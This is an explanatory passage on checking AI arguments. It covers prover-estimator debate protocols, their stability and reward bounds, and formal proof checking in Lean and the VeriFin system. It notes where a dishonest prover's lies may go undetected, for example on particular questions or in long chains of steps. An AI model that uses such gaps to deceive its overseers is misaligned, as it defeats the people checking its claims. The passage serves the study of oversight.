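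In a simple version of the number example, exactly one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still say that exactly one is false. It can therefore reject the conclusion without being far wrong about any part. The prover has to guess which claim to challenge, so it will usually pick a true one, where the estimate is only ten percentage points off. If the estimator treats that claim the same way, the next error will be about one point.

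Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match a dishonest prover on average without using vastly more computation. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if several conditions hold.

The most restrictive condition is stability, which means that small doubts about the parts must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a ρ × 1% chance of changing. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority would require discrediting a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all ten of its steps, ρ is 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%.

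The method therefore does badly on long chains of essential steps. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of (1/ρ)^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. A reward that small would be hard to notice in training. The method may also reject a correct argument that depends on such a chain, though this is a safer mistake than accepting a false argument.

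The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller question its argument raises, and the human judgments in the last round must be right. Each level can have only a few claims, because the bound on the estimator's work grows about eightfold with every claim added. The protection against dishonesty holds on average over many questions, so a particular lie may go undetected.

These theorems are about ideal players, which training real models may not produce. An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

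### Proofs that a program checks

A proof assistant is meant to prevent that kind of mistake. In Lean, a widely used one, the author writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules and from earlier results. If the program accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows from its assumptions.

Length then no longer affects accuracy. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors will rarely catch all of them when there are many, but a checker that catches every invalid step is as accurate on a proof with 50,000 steps as on one with 50. The longer proof only takes more computing time.

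Splitting is also safe, because each intermediate result includes all of its conditions. "France has a population of 64.5 million" could not reach the next step without its year. The trick with the ten ranges also fails, because the author would have to prove that each range contains no factor, and for at least one range no such proof exists, whether or not the critic knows which one.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what the author meant. The program will normally reject a proof with a sign error in the middle, but a sign error in the theorem itself may produce a different theorem that is also true, and the program will accept a proof of that. A formula that looks right may also mean something else because of how its terms are defined. In Lean, for example, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if the author has declared the numbers to be natural numbers. The reader must also check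 that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption that effectively assumes the conclusion.

That is usually a much smaller job than checking the proof, since a three-line theorem can have a 300-page proof. But the formal description of what a large program should do may itself run to many pages, and anyone reading it faces the same problems as a reviewer of any long document.

Most reports, charts and transcripts can't be turned into formal proofs, though parts of them can. *SoK* describes a system called VeriFin that turns claims about company finances into arithmetic and has a program check them against official filings. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. A checker that rejected everything would also accept none, so the share of correct claims a checker accepts matters just as much.

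Even a perfect check of this kind leaves some errors for human readers to catch. *SoK* notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer things beyond its literal meaning. For example, a report might correctly state that sales rose 10% last quarter but omit that they fell 40% the quarter before.
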